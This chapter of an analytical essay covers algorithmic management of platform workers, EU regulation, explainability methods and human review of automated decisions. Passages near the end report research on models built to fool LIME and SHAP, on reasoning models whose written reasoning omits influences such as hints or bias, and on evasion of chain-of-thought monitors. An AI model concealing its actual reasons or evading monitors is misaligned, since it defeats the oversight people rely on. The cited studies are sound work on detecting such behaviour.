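Unions in private industry increasingly bargained over time study instead of trying to abolish it. In 1941 the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union set up its own management engineering department. When an employer proposed a piece rate for sewing a sleeve, the union could send someone able to time the job and dispute the allowance.

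### Braverman on the loss of skill

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made Taylor central to a theory of modern work. Braverman argued that management first collects workers' knowledge, then reserves planning for itself, and finally uses its monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of the work. Workers who only carry out instructions need less training, which makes them cheaper to employ and easier to replace. Braverman thought this was happening in offices as well as factories.

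Taxi driving fits his account fairly well. A driver who has spent years learning a city's streets has a skill that passengers need and newcomers lack. Once an app plots the route, a newcomer can do much the same job, and the experienced driver loses most of his bargaining advantage.

Critics accused Braverman of generalising from the skilled craftsman, who had never been typical, and of overlooking the new skills that machinery requires. Andrew Friedman pointed out in 1977 that employers often give valued workers more discretion because close supervision is expensive and causes resentment. Michael Burawoy, who had worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory, described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) how operators treated production targets as a game and so helped to keep the system running. Braverman also deliberately left out workers' resistance, so his account makes management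 look more powerful than it was at Watertown.

These objections weaken his claim that deskilling is the general tendency of modern work more than his point about the separation of planning from execution. Australia's aged-care assessors still need to be skilled interviewers, but they no longer have the power to act on what they learn.

### Management by software

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed research on it and identified six mechanisms. Employers use the software to direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

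A courier might meet all six methods of control in one evening. Her app hides the destination until she accepts a delivery (restricting) and suggests that she wait near the station (recommending). It logs her movements (recording) and collects scores from her customers (rating). She gets a bonus for finishing twenty deliveries (rewarding), while a courier whose score has fallen loses his account to someone on the waiting list (replacing). Taylor would have recognised most of this, but Kellogg and her colleagues argue that software goes further than earlier methods because it covers more of the work, responds at once and is harder for workers to understand.

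Such tools have spread from delivery and taxi apps to cleaning, care work and translation, as Simet and Bacciarelli describe in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). In an OECD study, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. They found at least one tool in use at 90 per cent of American firms, 79 per cent of firms in the four European countries and 40 per cent of Japanese firms. These figures include ordinary software for scheduling or recording hours, so they do not show how many firms let software manage their staff. More tellingly, about 27 per cent of managers said they could not easily follow the tools' logic.

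Evidence from workers is mostly about pay and conditions. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a French survey, published in March 2026, of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. The workers averaged 63 hours a week and earned less than four euros an hour after expenses. Software may contribute to the long hours and low pay, but so do a large supply of couriers with few other choices and the lack of a minimum wage for the self-employed.

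### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest legal case about algorithmic management so far began with French Uber drivers who had lost access to the app. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took their complaint to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. It passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

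On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over its conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case rested on complaints from 171 drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Software had temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions. European data protection law generally forbids companies to make decisions with such serious effects by software alone. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

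The drivers suspected of fraud seemed to have taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it no longer did so, which is a weaker claim. The authority and Uber therefore disagree about whether anyone looked at those cases before the accounts closed. Uber has appealed, and the court may have to decide that question.

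Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason, so it leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the authority has not published its own total. The number of drivers affected is also a poor measure of what each one lost, since a driver who depended on the app stopped earning from it as soon as the software blocked him. The fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent, and it may be reduced or overturned on appeal, as other large European privacy fines have been.

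The authority says Uber has stopped the practices. Drivers are now seeking compensation. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes one collective action on behalf of around 240,000 drivers and plans for another involving about 19,000. Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver who is preparing the second, had asked Uber for all the data it held on him and says he got partial answers or none. Drivers working with Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who runs a data-rights association in Geneva, eventually obtained enough records to piece together parts of the system. The records covered how long a driver had waited, where he had been and how many rides he had refused.

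They did not establish what Uber did with the information. Some drivers suspect that refusing rides leads to fewer offers later, and one told Swissinfo that he often waits while others beside him get work. Uber says it is "completely false" that it adjusts prices or offers to a driver's past behaviour. Without knowing the allocation rule, a driver in this position cannot tell whether he is being penalised or is just unlucky.

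### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive, which is aimed at this kind of management. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write its requirements into their own law. The directive covers digital labour platforms, which around 43 million people in the EU work through.

Under the EU Platform Work Directive, a platform that directs and controls someone's work is presumed to be an employer unless it proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the facts of the work, including any automated monitoring, count for more than the wording of the contract. Platforms may not monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty, process data on their emotional state or try to predict whether they will join a union. They must also tell workers which automated systems monitor or make decisions about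 them.

Only a human may suspend or close an account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Staff who oversee the software need the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part.

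The directive also requires platforms to consult those representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system, and it lets the representatives call in an expert of their choice. The garment workers' union had to create this right for itself. If a platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it normally has to pay for the expert.

Most of this was not yet enforceable when the deadline passed. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) cites a survey by the news site EUobserver, which found that four of the 27 member states had transposed the directive in time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Several others, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had met some of its requirements. Germany, the largest member state, had still not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany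 advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments delayed in the hope that the EU would weaken the rules, as employers' groups had asked. The European Commission can take late states to court, but that is slow. Meanwhile, couriers in those countries will have to rely mainly on existing data protection and employment law.

### Can a learned rule be bargained over?

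Taylor's factory and a modern platform both concentrate knowledge in the part of the organization that plans the work, and leave workers to respond to its output. The bigger differences are in what workers receive and what they can do with it.

| Point of comparison | Taylor's factory | Management by software |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Timed observation of skilled workers | Written conditions, or a model trained on past jobs and ratings |
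| What the worker sees | A card with the method and the time allowed | An offer, a score or a notice that the account is closed |
| Who can state the rule | The planner who wrote the card | The company if people wrote the rule; perhaps nobody if a model learned it |
| How to check the result | Time the job again | Obtain the data and try to infer the rule |
| When the rule changes | When planners study the job again | Whenever the company updates the software |

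Suppose a machinist's card allows twelve minutes for a job, with three for setting up, seven for drilling and two for rest. His union representative can object that setting up takes five minutes because the clamp is worn. Anyone with a watch can test this, and if the representative is right, management and the union know which number to change.

Suppose a delivery platform uses a learned model with sixty inputs to decide which courier gets each order. A courier returns from two weeks of illness and gets half as many offers as before. A manager can rerun the model without the gap in her record and see whether her ranking improves. If it does, the manager knows that the absence counted against her but still has no stated reason why it should. The planner in Taylor's system at least knew what his three minutes for setting up were supposed to cover. When the company retrains the model the next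 month, the effect may grow or disappear.

Her union could still bargain, but over different things. It could demand that the model ignore absences, or that every logged-in courier receive a minimum number of offers or a minimum hourly payment. None of these demands requires anyone to understand the model. The minimum payment is probably easier to enforce than a ban on using absences. Couriers can check the payment against their own earnings, while the ban may fail if the model can infer absences from other records.

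Taylor's system was less open than it can sound. A card showed how long a job should take but not how the planners had calculated the time. Taylor said that the records behind the system in an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages. He also thought that the man best suited to handling pig iron was "so stupid that the word 'percentage' has no meaning to him", which suggests he had little interest in discussing the allowance for rest with such workers.

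The rules of modern platforms are often simple. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) describes a ratings threshold below which the software deactivated a driver. Management could have printed that rule on a card. The driver's difficulty came partly from secrecy and partly from the ratings themselves. A passenger who gives one star because of the traffic does not have to say so, and the driver cannot time the ride again to prove the rating wrong.

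Workers have also won cases without seeing the software. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against its riders. Riders who cancelled a booked shift too late lost priority in choosing later shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. The unions that sued won by showing how this rule affected sick and striking riders.

### What the earlier resistance suggests

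The Watertown moulders went on strike against the stopwatch method itself, rather than asking for a kinder official to apply it. Congress first restricted the method less than four years later, through its control of funding. The Uber drivers relied on a complaint to a regulator and waited about six years for a fine that is still under appeal, although they also had to establish facts that the moulders could see for themselves.

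The stopwatch ban was narrow and left much of Taylor's system in place. Managers at an arsenal could no longer time a moulder, but they could still plan his work and set his tasks by other means. A ban on automatic dismissal has a similar gap. If a platform must have a person approve each deactivation but may freely reduce a driver's offers, it can cut his income to almost nothing while his account stays open. The directive partly covers this with its duties to explain and evaluate other automated decisions. Those duties are likely to matter more to most drivers than the rule on dismissal.

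The examples of Hoxie's inquiry and the garment workers' engineers suggest giving workers their own technical help. A driver can learn little from a spreadsheet of his own rides, but an expert with the records of thousands of drivers could compare drivers who refused many rides with similar drivers who refused few. This requires the platform to hand over usable data and someone to pay for the work. It also requires an organisation that can act on the findings, which is harder to build among couriers who seldom meet than among moulders in one foundry.

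### Where the analogy misleads

Taylor believed that workers were hiding information from their employers, and he sent in observers to get it. On a platform such as Uber, the company holds most of the information. It knows what every passenger paid and where every driver waited, while each driver sees only his own part. Openness threatened Taylor's workmen, because an employer who knew how fast they could work might cut the rate, but it is often the first thing an Uber driver demands from the company.

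Control also works differently when software rates results without prescribing a method. A supervisor told Schmidt when to walk. A driver can choose his own hours and way of working as long as his ratings stay high, but he has to guess what keeps them high. Warehouse staff who follow a route plotted by software are closer to Taylor's model, as are clerks who must type facts into fixed fields.

The analogy is weakest for people who do not work for the organisation. Taylor needed Schmidt's labour and had to offer him 70 cents more a day to get it. A benefits agency needs nothing from the woman who claims a winter payment, so she has nothing to withhold. She also has no shared workplace where she can compare her experience with others'. Job seekers in Australia each received the news alone when Services Australia unlawfully cancelled their payments.

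## Can an explanation take the place of inspection?

A job seeker whose payments stop, or a courier who stops getting offers, usually wants to know why. If a learned model made the decision, it may be impossible to trace the reason through the model. The deployer can still provide a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards and that may not match what the model computed.

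Such methods are attractive because they don't require changes to the model. The invented hardship agency could keep its 400 decision trees and still send every refused claimant a short list of reasons. How useful the list is depends on how the method produces it and what the reader wants to do with it.

### LIME and the altered copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best-known explanation methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME works on any model that someone can run, even if they cannot inspect its internals.

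To explain the refusal of the winter payment, the program would make several thousand copies of the woman's file and randomly change some facts in each, such as her savings or the length of her tenancy. It would run every copy through the agency's model and record the totals. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to those totals, using perhaps six of the forty facts and giving more weight to the copies most like her real file. She might learn that her savings counted for minus 0.05, her tenancy for minus 0.04 and her young child for plus 0.03.

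The method relies on most curves looking straight over a short enough distance. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case in question, there may be no simple sum that describes it. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and telling the user. Someone also has to decide how similar a copy must be to count. Because the copies are random, two runs can produce different lists. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. A claimant who received two different lists, with no change to her file or the model, would have good reason to doubt both.

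### A SHAP calculation by hand

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. In SHAP, the players are the facts in a file, and the winnings are the gap between this person's score and the average score. The share of fact *i* is:

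$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of facts, *S* is any group of them that leaves out fact *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the facts in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that average prediction when fact *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights these changes so that every order of revealing the facts counts equally.

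Suppose a lender's model uses only two facts to predict the percentage chance that an applicant will repay.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 96 | 84 |
| Lower income | 76 | 24 |

The four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average prediction is 70. The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or above. An applicant with a lower income and a missed payment scores 24 and is refused. SHAP divides the 46-point gap between her score and the average between these two facts about her. With two facts, the fraction in the formula is always one half, so each fact's share is the average of its contributions over the two orders in which the facts can be added.

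- If income comes first, the prediction falls from 70 to 50, the average for people with lower incomes. The missed payment then takes it from 50 to 24. Income accounts for 20 points and the missed payment for 26.
- If the missed payment comes first, the prediction falls from 70 to 54, and income then takes it to 24. The missed payment accounts for 16 points and income for 30.

Averaging the two gives −25 for income and −21 for the missed payment, and 70 − 25 − 21 = 24. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley's method is the only one that makes the shares add up this way, gives missing facts a share of zero, and never lowers a fact's share when the model comes to depend on it more.

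The applicant could still easily misread the result, because SHAP divides up a gap and does not predict what happens when a fact changes. She might think that a higher income would have added 25 points, leaving her at 49 and still without a loan. In fact it would have taken her to 84, and either change alone would have got her the loan.

The shares also depend on whom the method compares her with. Suppose four in five of the lender's applicants have lower incomes, and missed payments are equally common in both income groups. The average prediction is then 58, and the same calculation gives minus 10 for income and minus 24 for the missed payment. The main reason for the refusal is now the missed payment instead of her income, although the model, the applicant and her score are unchanged and neither answer is a mistake.

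With forty facts there are about 1.1 trillion groups to consider, so software takes shortcuts. For many models, it estimates the shares from a sample.

### "You would have been approved if"

An applicant may care less about how much each factor counted than about what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling her this. A program searches for the smallest change to her file that would reverse the model's result, using some measure of how far apart two files are. It might report, "you would have been approved with 3,000 more income." Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without anyone having to disclose the model's internal logic.

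Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered file through it. A counterfactual can also help someone find a mistake in their file. If the agency had told the woman in its letter that she would have received her winter payment with savings of 1,900, she would have known to send in the bank statement showing 1,300.

Counterfactuals are less dependable as advice. Several different changes may reverse a refusal, and someone has to choose which to mention. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that finding the "smallest" change means measuring unlike facts on one scale, and that the training data alone cannot determine how many pounds of income equal a month of tenancy. The change must also correspond to something a person can do. Choosing which change to mention gives the deployer considerable power.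 A lender could tell an applicant to earn £3,000 more and leave out that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

The advice can also go out of date. Suppose she works extra shifts for eight months, earns the 3,000 and applies again, but the lender has retrained its model and refuses her. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) focuses on keeping advice valid when a model changes. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) adds that advice can stop working because people follow it. If rejected programmers learn that they need more activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, many may use tools that generate it. Activity will then no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model may give it no weight. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to make some loans that its newer model would reject.

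In benefits decisions, such advice can be perverse, because an agency should not encourage a family to run down its savings to qualify for help.

### Explanations that persuade without being faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. People often judge explanations by whether they sound sensible, which doesn't show that they are faithful.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the researchers who examined COMPAS, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, and nobody would then need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person reading it cannot tell whether her case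 is one of them.

Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output can be wrong about how the model works. In the American court records Rudin has studied, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the outputs of a model that never uses race. She thinks ProPublica mistook such a rule for a description of how COMPAS works.

The opposite error is more useful to a dishonest developer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that based decisions on a protected trait and hid this from both methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of a person's file, many of which do not look like real people. A file for a 19-year-old with a thirty-year tenancy, for example, is almost certainly a product of the explanation method. The researchers' program learned to recognise such files. In a test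 on the COMPAS data, it judged realistic files by race and artificial ones by harmless facts. LIME then mostly reported the harmless facts as the important ones, while SHAP was harder to fool.

This kind of attack takes deliberate effort, and there is little evidence of how often developers attempt it. But *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) found that developers could retrain image-recognition networks to change their explanations drastically with little loss of accuracy. A regulator who accepts a company's own explanations as evidence is therefore relying on the company's honesty.

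### Models simple enough to read

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models people can read. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS derived from the Broward County records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

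CORELS is still machine learning, because the program finds the rules in the data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of:

*share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules*

The developer chooses λ. At 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for these records in under a minute.

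Short lists also leave less room for typing errors. If staff get one entry in a hundred wrong, and the errors are independent, about three-quarters of COMPAS files with 137 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of files with three entries.

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an unreadable one, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something, which covers most loan and benefit decisions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

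Matching COMPAS is a low bar, since experts designed that tool by hand. She replies that standard machine-learning methods did no better at predicting reoffending. That is a good answer for reoffending, but other problems need their own comparison. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, since one percentage point affects thirty people a day at an agency that settles 3,000 claims a day. Readable models also take more skilled work to build, and she accepts that readability is much harder to define for images.

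She thinks the most serious obstacle is commercial, because a company can't easily charge for a rule that fits on a postcard. She suggests banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform. The weaker proposal is easier to defend, because it would be little burden in most cases and without the comparison nobody knows what they gain by using an opaque model.

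A readable rule can still be a bad one. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never been in trouble. Most people would not accept that as grounds for keeping someone in jail, and they can object to it because the rule is readable.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the usual hope that people who see a system's reasons will recognise when it is mistaken or discriminating. An influential set of experiments gave this hope little support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which used either two facts or eight, and others saw only its prediction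 and which facts it used. Everyone got the same prediction for a given apartment.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but this did not make them better at using the model. The test included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

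The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. Participants with the formula also did better in an experiment where everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing the model. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with nothing at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained officials.

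Professionals have not clearly done better. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. According to Barot, clinicians did about equally well overall with and without the recommendations, and worse than the software alone.

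Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested SHAP-style explanations in conditions closer to office work. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of individual cases. They saw the model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the unknown facts. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy or speed, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Three clearly made reviewers more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

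*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when people saw a model's answers without explanations. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, it answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing its two leading answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76, where they most needed to think for themselves. The imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

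Some explanations do help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that a system was unreliable. People were also more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation and a written one conflicted. These explanations, like the note about the odd apartment, drew attention to a problem. A tidy chart of reasons for a wrong answer may draw attention away from the error.

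### Reasons written by a language model

An agency can now ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read a whole file and recommend a decision. The model will also write out its reasoning, which can look just like an official's justification, with references to the rules and the claimant's letters. But it produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the stated reasons may not be what led to the recommendation.

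Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding something to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

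In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a test closer to a real decision. They had several models screen job applications that differed only in details indicating the candidate's race and sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

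Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore a fairly good way to catch an elaborate plan, but it works poorly for catching prejudice, because a model can react to a person's name without writing out any reasoning.

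Even this benefit may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. The statement is more believable because it does not serve the company's commercial interests. A deployer that relies on reading a model's reasoning would have to test whether the reasoning is still informative in each new version.

An agency could instead adopt the text as its own official reasons and defend them on appeal. Like the magistrate's reasons for refusing bail, they would give a lawyer something to test even if they were not what actually caused the decision. But an official would have to check them against the file and the law before signing. A language model can argue just as fluently for the opposite decision, so fluency is not evidence that the decision is right.

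### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to examine the computation directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The tracing showed that the model's explanation of this answer was wrong.

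The researchers could also suppress particular internal features and observe how the answer changed, which is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation. But their tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it worked on a simplified substitute that did not fully reproduce the model. A benefit claim, which may run to dozens of pages, could be harder to trace. Methods like this can sometimes show that a certain concept influenced an output, but they are much further from showing that nothing else did. An agency would need to rule out other influences if a claimant accused it of considering her nationality.

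Karvonen and Marks used a related technique to locate and neutralise the internal signals for race and sex, which reduced the gap in interview rates to below 2.5 per cent. This makes future decisions fairer, but it does not explain why any particular candidate missed an interview.

### What the explanation is for

Software developers have the most to gain from approximate explanations, because they can examine many cases and test their suspicions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online posts as Christian or atheist. It was right 94 per cent of the time on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy fell to 57 per cent on a fresh collection of websites. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on the original test, at 89 per cent, but reached 69 per cent on the websites.

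In another of their tests, 27 graduate students judged a program that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Ten trusted it before seeing the explanations and three afterwards, but the researchers had planted this fault and made it easy to see. A wrong explanation is also more serious for a claimant than for a developer, who might lose an afternoon to it. The claimant gets only one explanation and may base her whole appeal on it.

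A claimant who appeals an agency's decision needs the facts it used, so that she can correct them, and a reason she can dispute. A counterfactual can help her find the fact that mattered. A list of SHAP values doesn't give her a reason to dispute, because no rule makes the payment depend on those values. If the agency cannot offer a readable rule, it could have an official decide the case afresh under the legal conditions for the payment and give reasons. A legal right to an explanation would help her more if it guaranteed this kind of review than if it guaranteed a chart of SHAP values.

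Someone trying to prove discrimination should not rely on the deployer's explanations at all, because a developer can easily manipulate them. Running pairs of realistic files that differ only in race or sex through the system gives better evidence, and would have exposed the discriminatory models that LIME failed to detect. Such pairs can miss a model that discriminates through postcodes, so an investigator also needs the results for whole groups. An investigator can do both tests without understanding the model, but needs access to the system or its records.

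Supervisors need to know which results to doubt. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes between measures that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI system. The apartment experiments give some support to the first kind. A clerk could record a provisional view of a claim before seeing the model's result, and the software could warn her when a claimant's earnings are more irregular than almost any in the training files. She would then know which part of the file to reread, though not how the model reached minus 0.08.

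## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A clerk who rereads a refused claimant's file may notice a mistake that no explanation would have revealed, but she may also overturn a correct refusal. Whether her review improves the agency's decisions depends on how often she does each, and on how often the model is wrong.

### When a second look adds errors

Let *e* be the share of the model's results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that the reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of right results that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of decisions that are wrong is:

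$$e(1-d)+(1-e)f$$

The first term covers the mistakes the reviewer misses and the second covers the mistakes she adds. Suppose the invented hardship agency's model decides 1,000 claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A clerk checks them all, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong results and overturns 3 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 20 of the 50 mistakes and leaves 30. Of the 950 right results, she overturns an average of 28.5. The agency therefore ends up with an average of 58.5 wrong decisions instead of 50.

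Her review reduces errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds, which means that *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing both sides by *ef* gives the condition:

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{1-e}{e}$$

When 5 per cent of results are wrong, the clerk must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one, but is only about 13 times as likely to do so. The required ratio rises quickly as the model improves.

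| Share of results that are wrong | Ratio *d*/*f* that review must exceed | Limit on *f* for a clerk who corrects 40% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The same clerk would be useful with a less accurate model. If 200 of the 1,000 results were wrong, she would reduce the errors to 144.

Fewer than half of her changes were right, but the agency could easily misread her record. She changed 48 or 49 results, which is about how many mistakes the model made, so the agency might conclude that she was finding nearly all of them. To learn *d* and *f*, someone has to recheck a sample of cases carefully, including some that she left alone.

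The formula gives every mistake equal weight, as do the accuracy figures for the invented fraud model. Suppose the 1,000 results are all refusals. The clerk then correctly pays 20 families who had been refused and wrongly pays about 28 others. If wrongly refusing a family is twice as bad as wrongly paying one, her corrections have a weight of 40 and her mistakes a weight of 28.5, so the review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors.

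### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias lowers *d*, because reviewers accept the machine's output even when they have evidence against it. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. A pilot makes an error of omission if he misses a problem because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission if he follows a wrong instruction that his other instruments contradict. A benefits clerk can make both kinds of error, by overlooking a doubtful claim that the software did not flag or by refusing a good one that it did.

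In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale, with suggestions from a simulated AI product that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

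Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 mistakes on those 40 images. At the rates above, the most experienced readers would make about 11.5, which is barely better, and the least experienced about 15, which is worse. The suggestions were deliberately wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a hospital would not buy a product with that error rate, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. They may overstate how well readers catch errors in practice, since readers who see a mistake every few images have more reason to stay alert than readers who see one a week.

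A smaller pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham gives a clue to how this happens. The team recorded where mammogram readers looked and what they decided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers that readers found fell by a median of 32 percentage points. Readers also fixed their eyes on the images less, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar but milder pattern. Clinicians with AI support diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the software was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong.

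People can also reject good advice, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. It often begins after someone sees the software make a mistake, and it raises *f*. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found something close to it in an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also mistakenly treated the prediction and their own opinion as independent evidence. More information about the patient did help. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should usually send a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

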